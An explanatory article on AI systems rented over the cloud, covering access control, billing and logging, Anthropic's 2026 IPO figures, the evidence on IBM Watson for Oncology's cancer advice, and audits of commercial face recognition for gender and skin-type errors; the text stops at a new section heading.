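# AI decision services rented over the cloud, from IBM's Watson to today's frontier models, and the control of who may use them

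## What it means to rent an AI system

In AI as a service, a provider sells access to a trained AI system over the internet. The customer pays by use or by subscription, and the system stays on computers that belong to the provider or to a cloud company that hosts it. Businesses rent translation, speech recognition, face matching and product recommendations this way, and more recently general-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT.

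The reasons for renting are mostly practical. Building a model takes a great deal of data, expensive computers and people with scarce skills. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) attributes the demand to the many organisations that want AI in their products but lack one or more of these. Renters also leave maintenance to the provider.

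A customer who rents an AI system does not receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights, such as a person who downloads an open-weight model, can run and alter the model without anyone's permission. A provider that keeps the weights can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everybody. Much of the safety case for renting models out, an approach called structured access, rests on that power. Renting also makes customers dependent on the provider. They cannot inspect the model to see why it gave a bad answer, and they may have no way to keep an old version that worked.

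### What is for hire

The most basic product is computing power. The customer rents processors, for an hour or for years, and runs its own software on them. The company that owns the machines can see the customer's account, payments and processor use, but it does not ordinarily know what the processors are calculating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents computing power to train its models and rent them out. In November 2026, its commitments to buy and lease came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

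Buying access to a general model is different. The customer sends in text or a picture and gets a result back, and the same model handles a contract, a computer program or a reply to a worried patient. The provider has built a capable model without deciding what it will be used for. This was already true of much simpler services. Javadi and colleagues point out that one customer might use an object recognition service in a warehouse and another might use the same one for video surveillance.

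A finished decision service is built for a specific purpose. The customer sends a case, such as a patient's record or a job application, and receives a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Because the provider knows what the output is for, it can test the service for that purpose and will find it harder to claim ignorance when something goes wrong.

Javadi and colleagues group general models and decision services as "pre-built", separate from the infrastructure customers use to build their own models. Distinguishing general models from decision services is more useful for questions of responsibility, though a customer can easily turn a general model into a decision service. An employer that rents a general model can create a hiring service with one sentence telling it to score each application from one to ten, and the model's developer may never find out.

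### The path of a request

Suppose a clinic uses a rented general model to run a chatbot on its website. A patient asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner.

Her question goes to the clinic's own software, which adds standing instructions (do not diagnose, send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number), the conversation so far, and perhaps a few lines from her record. The software sends all of this to the provider through an API, or application programming interface, the channel by which a customer's programs send requests to the model and get results back. The provider sees only what the software sends, so it receives her name unless the clinic has removed it.

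The provider's servers then check the sender's identity. The package carries a key, a long secret string that the clinic received when it opened its account, and the servers match the key to that account. The provider can now see which account is calling, from what internet address and at what time, and it can reject a key that is unknown or cancelled. The check establishes only that the sender has the clinic's key, so a thief who has copied the key will also pass.

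Then the servers check which models the account may use, with which capabilities, and how many requests it may send per minute. A provider can enforce these limits strictly without reading the content of the requests. Javadi and colleagues found that in 2020 Microsoft limited the rate of requests to its face service and Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in a single image. Such limits restrict large customers whether their reasons are good or bad, and they do nothing about harm on a small scale.

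The package now reaches the model, which produces an answer. The provider may also use safety filters, usually classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label requests or answers (as dangerous, for instance) so that the provider can block or review them. A filter can run before the model, after it, or both, and the model's own training may also lead it to decline some requests. This is the only stage at which the provider can stop a particular answer because of its content. But the filter has no information about the user beyond what is in the package. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller reads much the same from a pharmacist, a novelist and a person in danger, so a filter strict enough to protect the person in danger will also block the pharmacist.

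The answer goes back to the clinic's software and from there to the patient, and the provider writes a log. Javadi and colleagues list what such a log can contain: metadata (the time, the internet address, the size of the request and the computing it used), the request and response themselves, and possibly by-products of the processing, such as the numerical description of a face that a recognition system makes. The provider can derive more from this data, for example a profile of how an account normally behaves. Logging happens too late to stop the answer about ibuprofen, but it can reveal patterns over thousands of requests, which the provider can use to question or suspend an account.

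The contract determines how much of a customer's requests and answers the provider keeps. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores none of them. Clinics have reason to want this because they handle private patient data, but it also suits customers who want to hide how they use the system.

### Who knows what

Four parties were involved in the patient's answer. The developer trained the model. A cloud host owns the data centre where the model runs, and often sells access to the model too. The clinic is the customer, which pays for access and may build a product on the model. The patient is the end user.

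The patient knows that her kidneys are weak but did not think to mention it. She probably does not know which model answered her or that her message left the clinic. The clinic knows its patients and wrote the instructions, but it does not know how often the model gets drug interactions wrong, and it may notice a change in the model only when the answers read differently. The host knows which customer it billed. The developer has test results for the model and, if the contract allows, the text of the exchange, but it cannot tell whether a nurse checks the answers before they go out or whether the patient took the pill.

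If the answer was wrong and she ends up in hospital, the developer and the clinic each have only part of the evidence, which means little by itself. The developer has one polite exchange among a great many, and the clinic has a complaint only if she connects the two events and makes one. The chain is often longer, because a clinic is more likely to buy its chatbot from a software firm that rents the model. The firm is then the developer's customer, and the clinic is one step further away.

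Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports from Anthropic's prospectus that these sales rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. How much Anthropic learns about these customers depends on what it and the cloud company have agreed to share. The partnership is also awkward because the cloud companies compete with Anthropic, whose prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

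### Billing by use

Providers charged by use well before language models were the main product. Javadi and colleagues compared Amazon, Microsoft and Google's prices for image analysis and found that all three billed broadly in line with use. Google charged for each feature applied to each image, so finding the faces and labelling the objects in one photograph counted as two units.

Language models are usually billed by the token, a small piece of text or other data that the model processes. At invented prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, if the patient's question and the text sent with it come to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 300, the exchange costs the clinic 1.25 cents, and 4,000 such exchanges cost $50. Longer work costs more. A chatbot typically resends the earlier conversation with every new message, and an agent, an AI system that uses tools to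 carry out a task in many steps, can use far more tokens on one job than a patient does in an evening.

A provider that charges by the request has to count requests. Javadi and colleagues conclude that some monitoring therefore exists before anybody has thought about misuse, and that it can serve as a starting point for looking for misuse. But billing requires only the account, the model, the date and the number of tokens, not the text. Under zero data retention, the provider can still see that the clinic sent 4,000 requests in March, and would notice if it sent 400,000 in April. It could not tell from the billing records that somebody had asked ten harmful questions.

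Metered billing also ties the provider's income to how much its customers use. Business customers paying by consumption brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly 80%, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after allowing for those who cut back or left. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives an estimate of 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing are also deducted.

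A provider that rents out an AI system loses revenue when it suspends an account. It also risks annoying honest customers, and many contracts, as Kahn notes, let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. These are fair reasons to doubt how hard any provider will look for misuse.

The incentive to keep a bad account is probably weaker at present than it appears. Anthropic says that demand for its models exceeds its computing capacity, and if so, the capacity freed by suspending one customer can go to another who pays. One bad account among thousands is also a small loss. The incentive would be stronger with a very large customer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that the five biggest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It would also be stronger if demand fell, because Anthropic owes much of the money for its computing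 whether or not anyone uses it. With the flat monthly subscriptions that many individuals pay, by contrast, a heavy user costs the provider money, so the provider has every reason to limit that user.

### The size of the trade

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks and companies' own announcements to gauge the size of this business. Anthropic then went public, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the prospectus the first largely audited look into the finances of a leading AI company.

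Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, a figure not yet audited, and more than half of that, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company's run rate, a projection of full-year revenue based on recent sales, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

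OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has no comparable public accounts. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report in August that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion. That figure is already out of date because the market is growing so fast, and Fortune cautioned that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

Customers' spending varies widely. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year before, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that employers pay on average under $75 a month for each person who uses Claude at work for something other than coding.

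None of this shows how much customers use the systems. Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it processes for customers, and revenue is a poor substitute because the price of a given task keeps falling. Anthropic says that its model Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to require companies to disclose token counts, much as oil companies have to report barrels as well as dollars. Their concern is for investors, but the gap also matters for safety, because nobody outside Anthropic can work out how many answers it sells in a day, let alone how many concern medication.

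### What the cases will ask

The patient with the blood thinner would want to know whether the answer was right, and whether anyone had checked that the system gives right answers to people like her. That question came up first and most plainly with IBM's Watson, which hospitals paid for advice on treating cancer. Face recognition raises a different worry, because even an accurate result can do harm, depending on what the customer uses it for. If a rented system harms someone, a court has to decide whether the provider, the customer or both are liable. A lawsuit over Workday's hiring software has begun to test this in the United States.

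A provider may not know who its customer is, because anyone who has an access key can use it and the company name on an account may be false. Spies, thieves and competitors have all had reasons to rent a model under somebody else's name.

By default, the provider decides who may use its system. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders have little say in that decision. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. The company also has a legal duty, set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. In 2026 providers began to rent their most capable models only to customers they had vetted, and the US government took an interest in who those customers were.

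## IBM Watson as a paid adviser to cancer doctors

Watson started as an IBM research project to build a computer that could win *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. IBM then used the name for a range of products, including Watson for Oncology, a decision service that advised hospitals by returning a list of treatments for each cancer patient. The quality of these lists proved hard to establish, and most published studies did not measure it.

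### How the quiz machine worked

A *Jeopardy!* contestant loses money for a wrong answer, so it is better to stay silent when unsure. Watson therefore needed both an answer and a good estimate of the chance that the answer was right, within about three seconds. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's team approached this problem. During play, Watson had no connection to the web and worked from a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books.

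One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The machine began by parsing the grammar and looking for the words that stand in for the answer, here "he", and for any word that gives the answer's type, such as "country" in another clue. At this stage it also split up clues that combine several facts, so that it could work on each part separately.

Watson then searched its texts in many ways at once and collected several hundred candidate answers for each clue. At this stage the team cared mainly about not missing the right answer, because no later step could recover it. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

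A quick check cut the candidate answers to around 100, and for each of these the machine ran another search with the candidate added to the words of the clue. For "Nixon", that search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the passage had in common, so Ford scored about as well as Nixon because both names are in the sentence. Another compared the grammar and gave Nixon the better score because he received the pardon. Others checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

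Finally the machine boiled the scores down to one number for each candidate. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the formula. Each score x gets a weight β, and the weighted scores add up to a total:

E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−E)), which converts the total, E, into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. The machine pressed the buzzer if its confidence in its best candidate passed a threshold, which depended on the state of the game. By 2010, when it attempted only the 70% of clues it was most confident about, it got about 85% of them right.

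The team used 25,000 old quiz clues with known right and wrong answers to set how much weight Watson gave each kind of evidence, then tested the result on further clues with known answers. Quiz questions are unusual in having undisputed answers, and there is often no such answer when a cancer patient has two plausible treatments. Her doctors may wait years to see how the chosen treatment turns out, and they can't observe how the other would have turned out.

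### From the quiz to the hospital

In November 2013 IBM announced that it would let outside software developers build on Watson over the cloud. Over the next few years it came to use the name for a catalogue of separate services that developers called through an API for transcribing speech, translating, running a chatbot, judging the tone of a text and labelling images. (The next case includes IBM's face recognition, which the company gave up in 2020.) Most of these services had little in common with the machine that won the quiz, so the win was poor evidence of how well any of them worked.

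Cancer care was one of IBM's priorities. In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed to have its specialists train Watson to advise on treatment. A few years later IBM was selling the product in Asia, although the training had covered only a handful of cancers, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). By 2018 IBM claimed that the product covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used it.

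MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, set out to build its own adviser with IBM. The Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to apply Watson to the existing records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia, to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reports that the university put the collaboration on hold indefinitely after costs got out of control. Auditors found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on it and had got around the university system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

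The auditors' finding concerns money and procedure, and it doesn't establish whether Watson's medical advice was good or bad. The project does show that a hospital could spend a large sum on an AI adviser without ending up with one.

### What a doctor sent and what came back

A doctor using Watson for Oncology entered case details such as the type and stage of the cancer, the patient's age and general fitness, and laboratory results. The service returned treatments in three groups. "Recommended" treatments (green) had clear evidence behind them. "For consideration" treatments (yellow) were possibly suitable alternatives. "Not recommended" treatments (red) had evidence against them, or there was some reason this patient should not have them.

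*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) reports that each treatment option came with reasons, supporting documents and instructions for the drugs, and that IBM updated the system every month or two.

Watson's colour labels were easier to read than a probability but harder to check. If the quiz-show version of Watson gave a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty should have been right, and IBM could check whether they were. A green label came with no such number, so a hospital that followed green-labelled advice for a year would not know what success rate it should have seen.

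### Training on invented patients

In July 2018 STAT, a medical news site, reported that MSK's specialists had trained the service on "synthetic" cases, meaning patients that doctors at MSK had made up. Its reporters had seen parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors taught the system which treatment to recommend. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and Norden complained that IBM had chosen the numbers without statistical advice.

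IBM had given customers a different impression. In February 2017, product information on its website referred to "thousands of historical cases". John Kelly, a senior vice president, said at an IBM event in 2018 that Watson had taken in all of MSK's data, including "historic patients and results".

According to MSK, Watson's training started with real patients' cases in 2014, while the product was still in development. IBM then decided that invented cases, designed to represent groups of actual MSK patients, would work better. MSK said that standards of care change quickly, so old records reflect old treatments, and that invented cases can cover a wider range of options than the hospital used.

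A patient's file from ten years ago does record the medicine of ten years ago, but it also records what happened to the patient afterwards, which a made-up case cannot do. The software could learn from a made-up case only what one or two doctors would prescribe. If those doctors were wrong about something, more such cases would have taught the software to be wrong more consistently. Nigam Shah of Stanford told STAT that customers believed they were getting the consensus of all of Sloan Kettering, when they were getting that of a small group within it.

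Jonathan Chen, also at Stanford, was more open to the method but wanted some validation that the invented cases resembled real ones. Nobody outside IBM and MSK could have provided it, because hospitals that rented Watson did not get the training cases.

### The unsafe recommendations

According to Norden's slides, IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had also found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns of severe or fatal haemorrhage and advises against giving the drug to patients with serious bleeding.

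This is an alarming mistake, but it is one case. MSK said it believed that the recommendation came up in IBM's testing and that no real patient received it, and pointed out that testing is meant to find such errors. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. Norden's account of ordinary use is more damaging. Some of the advice departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a standard American reference, and the product was slow to take in new research. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that his hospital had bought it "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases, which a hospital that advertises its AI adviser has little reason to tell the public.

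IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to customers and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the past year that included national guidelines for several cancers. HealthExec reported that IBM also called STAT's account out of date. Both claims may be true, since the slides were a year old when STAT published them. But IBM executives were publicly praising the product while Norden was describing these problems to management, and customers had no independent way to check which account matched the service they were paying for.

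The main safeguard was the doctor's own judgement, which MSK stressed the tool was there to supplement. That is probably enough for the bevacizumab error, because an oncologist should know not to give that drug to a bleeding patient. It is less reliable when the recommended regimen is only somewhat worse than the best one. Junior doctors are also the least likely to notice a bad recommendation, yet Zhou and colleagues list among the service's advantages that it helps them recommend treatments with more confidence.

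Hospitals could also have tested the product on their own patients before relying on it. *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), from the research firm Advisory Board, advises buyers to ask for a track record with similar patients and for proof on the hospital's own data before committing fully. Many hospitals did run tests, but these generally measured how often Watson agreed with their doctors.

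### How often Watson agreed with the doctors

At large cancer hospitals, a tumour board of oncologists, surgeons, pathologists and radiologists often decides a patient's treatment. In the usual study, researchers took cases a board had discussed, ran them through Watson, and counted an agreement if the board's choice was among Watson's green or yellow options.

Many of these studies were small. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reviewed six months of charts at a single hospital and analyzed 69 patients. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at the same hospital. The larger studies included one of 638 breast cancer patients in India and one of 656 colon cancer patients in Korea.

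Agreement between Watson and doctors was often high. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several results from India, where agreement was 93% for breast cancer, 96.4% for lung, 92.7% for rectal and 81% for colon. A Thai study of 590 cases across nine cancers found 81% agreement on past cases and 80% on new ones, but agreement on the past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, but only 72% for those with stage II rectal cancer.

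Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies from China, India and Korea, with 2,463 patients. Their headline figure is 81.5% agreement, based on the 1,807 patients in the eight studies with enough detail. Their breakdown by stage adds up to 84.2%, and they do not explain the difference. The yellow category has a much larger effect. When they counted only green options as agreement, the figure for all 2,463 patients was 52.7%.

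The table gives both counts by type of cancer, with percentages worked out from the patient numbers of Zhou and colleagues.

| Cancer | Board's choice was green or yellow | Board's choice was green |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 89% of 890 patients | 61% of 890 |
| Colorectal | 85% of 398 | 55% of 1,054 |
| Lung | 80% of 374 | 36% of 374 |
| Stomach | 58% of 107 | 30% of 107 |

In more than half of the lung cancer cases counted as agreement, the board chose a treatment that Watson had listed only as an alternative. Whether these cases should count is a matter of judgment, because a doctor reading the screen from the top would have seen a different treatment first.

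For most cancers, agreement was also lower in advanced disease, where a hospital would probably most want a second opinion. With both colours counted, it dropped from 91% in stages I to III to 82% in stage IV for breast cancer, and from 91% to 75% for colorectal cancer. Agreement rose for lung cancer, though Zhou and colleagues caution that one of the lung studies had few early-stage patients.

Much of the disagreement between Watson and local doctors came from which drugs were available and affordable, not from medical judgement. In a Chinese study of lung cancer, agreement was 65.8%. By the study's calculation, it would rise to 93.2% if Watson offered icotinib and Endostar, two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of the ones it recommended. Some drugs on Watson's list were not on sale in China, and others cost more than patients could pay. Watson was trained in New York, and its recommendations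 did not reflect these conditions. The study also left out 33 of its original 182 patients because Watson did not support their cases. Counting those as failures would have lowered agreement to about 54%.

In other disagreements, the board had information that the software lacked. One lung cancer patient also had active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiation that Watson recommended could have let the tuberculosis spread and killed him quickly, so his doctors treated the infection first. A colon cancer patient had a poor kidney test result, so Watson left out a common drug combination. The doctors suspected a temporary dip, tested again a week later and gave the drugs. The board was surely right in both cases, and Watson's score rightly fell. The problem is that the score fell by the same amount when a patient could not afford trastuzumab.

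### What 93 agreements in 100 leave open

At each of two invented hospitals, Watson and the board recommend treatment for the same 100 patients and agree on 93 of the patients. For simplicity, each patient has one right treatment.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 83 | 90 |
| Both wrong, with the same treatment | 10 | 3 |
| Only the board right | 7 | 0 |
| Only Watson right | 0 | 7 |
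| Board right in total | 90 | 90 |
| Watson right in total | 83 | 97 |

Both hospitals would report 93% agreement, and both boards are right nine times in ten. But if doctors switched to Watson's advice, seven more patients out of 100 would get the wrong treatment at hospital A, while seven more would get the right one at hospital B. The agreement figure therefore can't be used to judge whether switching would help or harm patients. Nobody at hospital A would look for the ten patients on whom Watson and the board made the same mistake, because those cases count as successes in the study.

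If two advisers agree on 93 cases in 100, the number that one gets right can differ from the other's by at most seven. High agreement with an excellent board is therefore some reassurance, but it cannot show that Watson is better than the board, which is presumably what a hospital with an excellent board would be paying for. Vincent The of MRDM, a Dutch company helping IBM introduce the product, told STAT that agreement did not interest him. He wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

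Counting agreements also gives every case the same weight. Recommending bevacizumab to a bleeding man lowers the score by one point in a hundred, the same as preferring one of two nearly equivalent drugs.

A high score is also easier to reach than it looks. Suppose 85 of those 100 patients have an ordinary form of the disease and get the standard regimen. A program that recommended that regimen for everyone would match the board's decision 85 times. Doctors who see the software's advice before they decide may also shift towards it. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of such systems, reports that agreement for a breast cancer tool called OncoDoc2 was 72.9% when staff meetings worked without it and 93.4% when they used it. Seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled either did not keep the two sets of decisions hidden from each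 other or did not describe how they did so. Zhou and colleagues think this makes no difference to the result, which is hard to accept given the OncoDoc2 figures.

In the Indian breast cancer study, the source of the 93%, the tumour board later reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. This was reasonable, because new treatments had arrived since the original decisions. But the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate.

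In 2017, Norden had told IBM's management much the same about the company's studies. He said they were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Serious customers, he wrote, would want evidence that the product improved compliance with guidelines, costs or quality of care, and he doubted that it would. He also warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" when IBM was already selling the system. IBM had a clear conflict of interest, because it controlled the product and had the money to test it properly, but stood to lose sales if the test went badly.

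A later study tried to find out who was right. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's option with the treatment that patients at a Bangkok hospital received, and asked a panel of oncologists to rate both without knowing which was which. The panel found the two treatments identical or equally acceptable in 187 of 313 pairs, and rejected at least one of them in 94. This is a much better design, and IBM employees co-wrote the paper, so the company was capable of supporting such a study. But "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, so the panel was still comparing Watson with doctors, not with patients' outcomes.

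Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, used old records to study prognosis for stomach cancer patients in China. Such records make it hard to tell whether following the software's advice affects survival. When doctors depart from standard advice, they usually have a reason, often that the patient is frail, and frailty affects survival whatever the treatment. A fair test would randomly choose which patients' doctors see the software's advice, and then follow the patients.

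### The sale, and how researchers test medical advice now

In 2022 IBM sold most of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, and the business became a separate company named Merative. The reported price was about $1 billion, a quarter of the roughly $4 billion IBM had spent building it.

IBM still uses the Watson name in watsonx, a platform it launched in 2023. Companies use it to rent general language models, made by IBM and other developers, and to build applications with them. A hospital could build a cancer adviser this way. The hospital or its software supplier would then be mostly responsible for testing the adviser on cancer patients, because IBM would not have sold them a cancer product.

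Some recent trials of language models in medicine address better questions than the Watson studies did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases and let a random half use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Graders who did not know which doctors had used the model marked the answers against a scheme written by experts. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Chen, who had asked for validation of Watson's invented patients, co-wrote the paper. This trial also used patients only on paper, but it had an answer key and compared doctors who had the tool with doctors who did not, which is the comparison a hospital needs before it pays for such a tool.

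*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ reliably in how they said they felt afterwards, so the benefit to health remains unproven. OpenAI staff helped write the paper, which calls for the same caution as IBM's part in the Watson studies, although the study was designed in a way that could have shown the tool didn't help.

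A good adviser can also fail because of the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,300 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than those who used whatever they would normally use at home. The people consulting the models left out details or did not pick the right suggestion from those the models made. A study of Watson that fed complete records into the software could not have detected this kind of problem.

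All three trials used models that providers have since replaced with stronger ones, so the exact figures are dated. The Watson studies had the same problem. Watson for Oncology had 11 releases in a year, so a hospital that read a study of it was probably already renting a different version.

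## Face recognition sold by Amazon, Microsoft and IBM

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals for one purpose, but Visual Recognition, sold under the same brand, analysed whatever pictures a customer sent. Microsoft had a similar service called Face, and Amazon had one called Rekognition. To use Rekognition, a customer opened a cloud account, gave a payment card and sent photographs, without having to explain whose faces they were or what would happen to those people afterwards.

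These services do two jobs, and the companies and their critics have argued a good deal about the difference. Face analysis describes a face, including where it is in the picture, whether it is smiling, and whether it looks male or female. Face recognition compares faces to decide whether two pictures show the same person. It can check one face against one photograph, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or search a collection for one face, as police do with arrest photographs.

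### An audit by two paying customers

The first widely noticed test of these services concerned face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii (Face++) could tell men from women. The researchers did not need the companies' cooperation, because they could send pictures through the API like any other customer.

The researchers built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist helped sort the faces into the six skin types of a standard medical scale, which the researchers then grouped into "lighter" and "darker". The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each service got wrong in 2017.

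| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's service misclassified roughly 94 of the about 270 darker-skinned women in the test set, an error rate of 35%. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%, so this is very poor for a commercial product.

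The figures in the last column depend heavily on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, an older collection of faces, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, IBM's service would have had an overall error rate of about 5% instead of 12%, even with the same error rate for each group. A company could have tested its product on such a collection in good faith and found little wrong. Customers had little information about accuracy, because none of the three companies had published figures for this task in its documentation. Megvii's terms also disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

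The African parliaments' photographs were often worse, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong. There were only 91 lighter-skinned members, which limits the comparison, but picture quality can't be the whole explanation. *Gender Shades* suggests that skin colour itself may matter less than face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the pictures used to train the services.

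### The retest, and Amazon's objection

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before publication. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, which customers got without installing anything. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Megvii and 17% at IBM.

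The retest also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Kairos, a small firm, misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women, and Amazon 31.4%. Amazon made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Public naming probably helped push the companies in the first audit to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

After the update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its service was at least 99% confident, while the auditors had counted every answer, as a customer who takes the more likely label would. IBM later tried to collect more varied faces, but it took photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, of people who had never agreed to help train face recognition.

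Amazon rejected the retest in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud business, objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had used face analysis to judge face recognition, which relies on different technology and training data. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures covering six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified gender. In a separate recognition test, the company had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at a confidence setting of 99%.

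Wood was right that a service can be bad at guessing gender and good at matching faces. But in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, many of which produced false matches in one-to-one checks 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Rekognition was not among the 189. Wood had explained that it could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud, and that its parts could not be tested in isolation under realistic conditions. Outsiders could pay to use it, as the auditors had, but could not run the software in a laboratory alongside its competitors.

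### Searching Congress for $12.33

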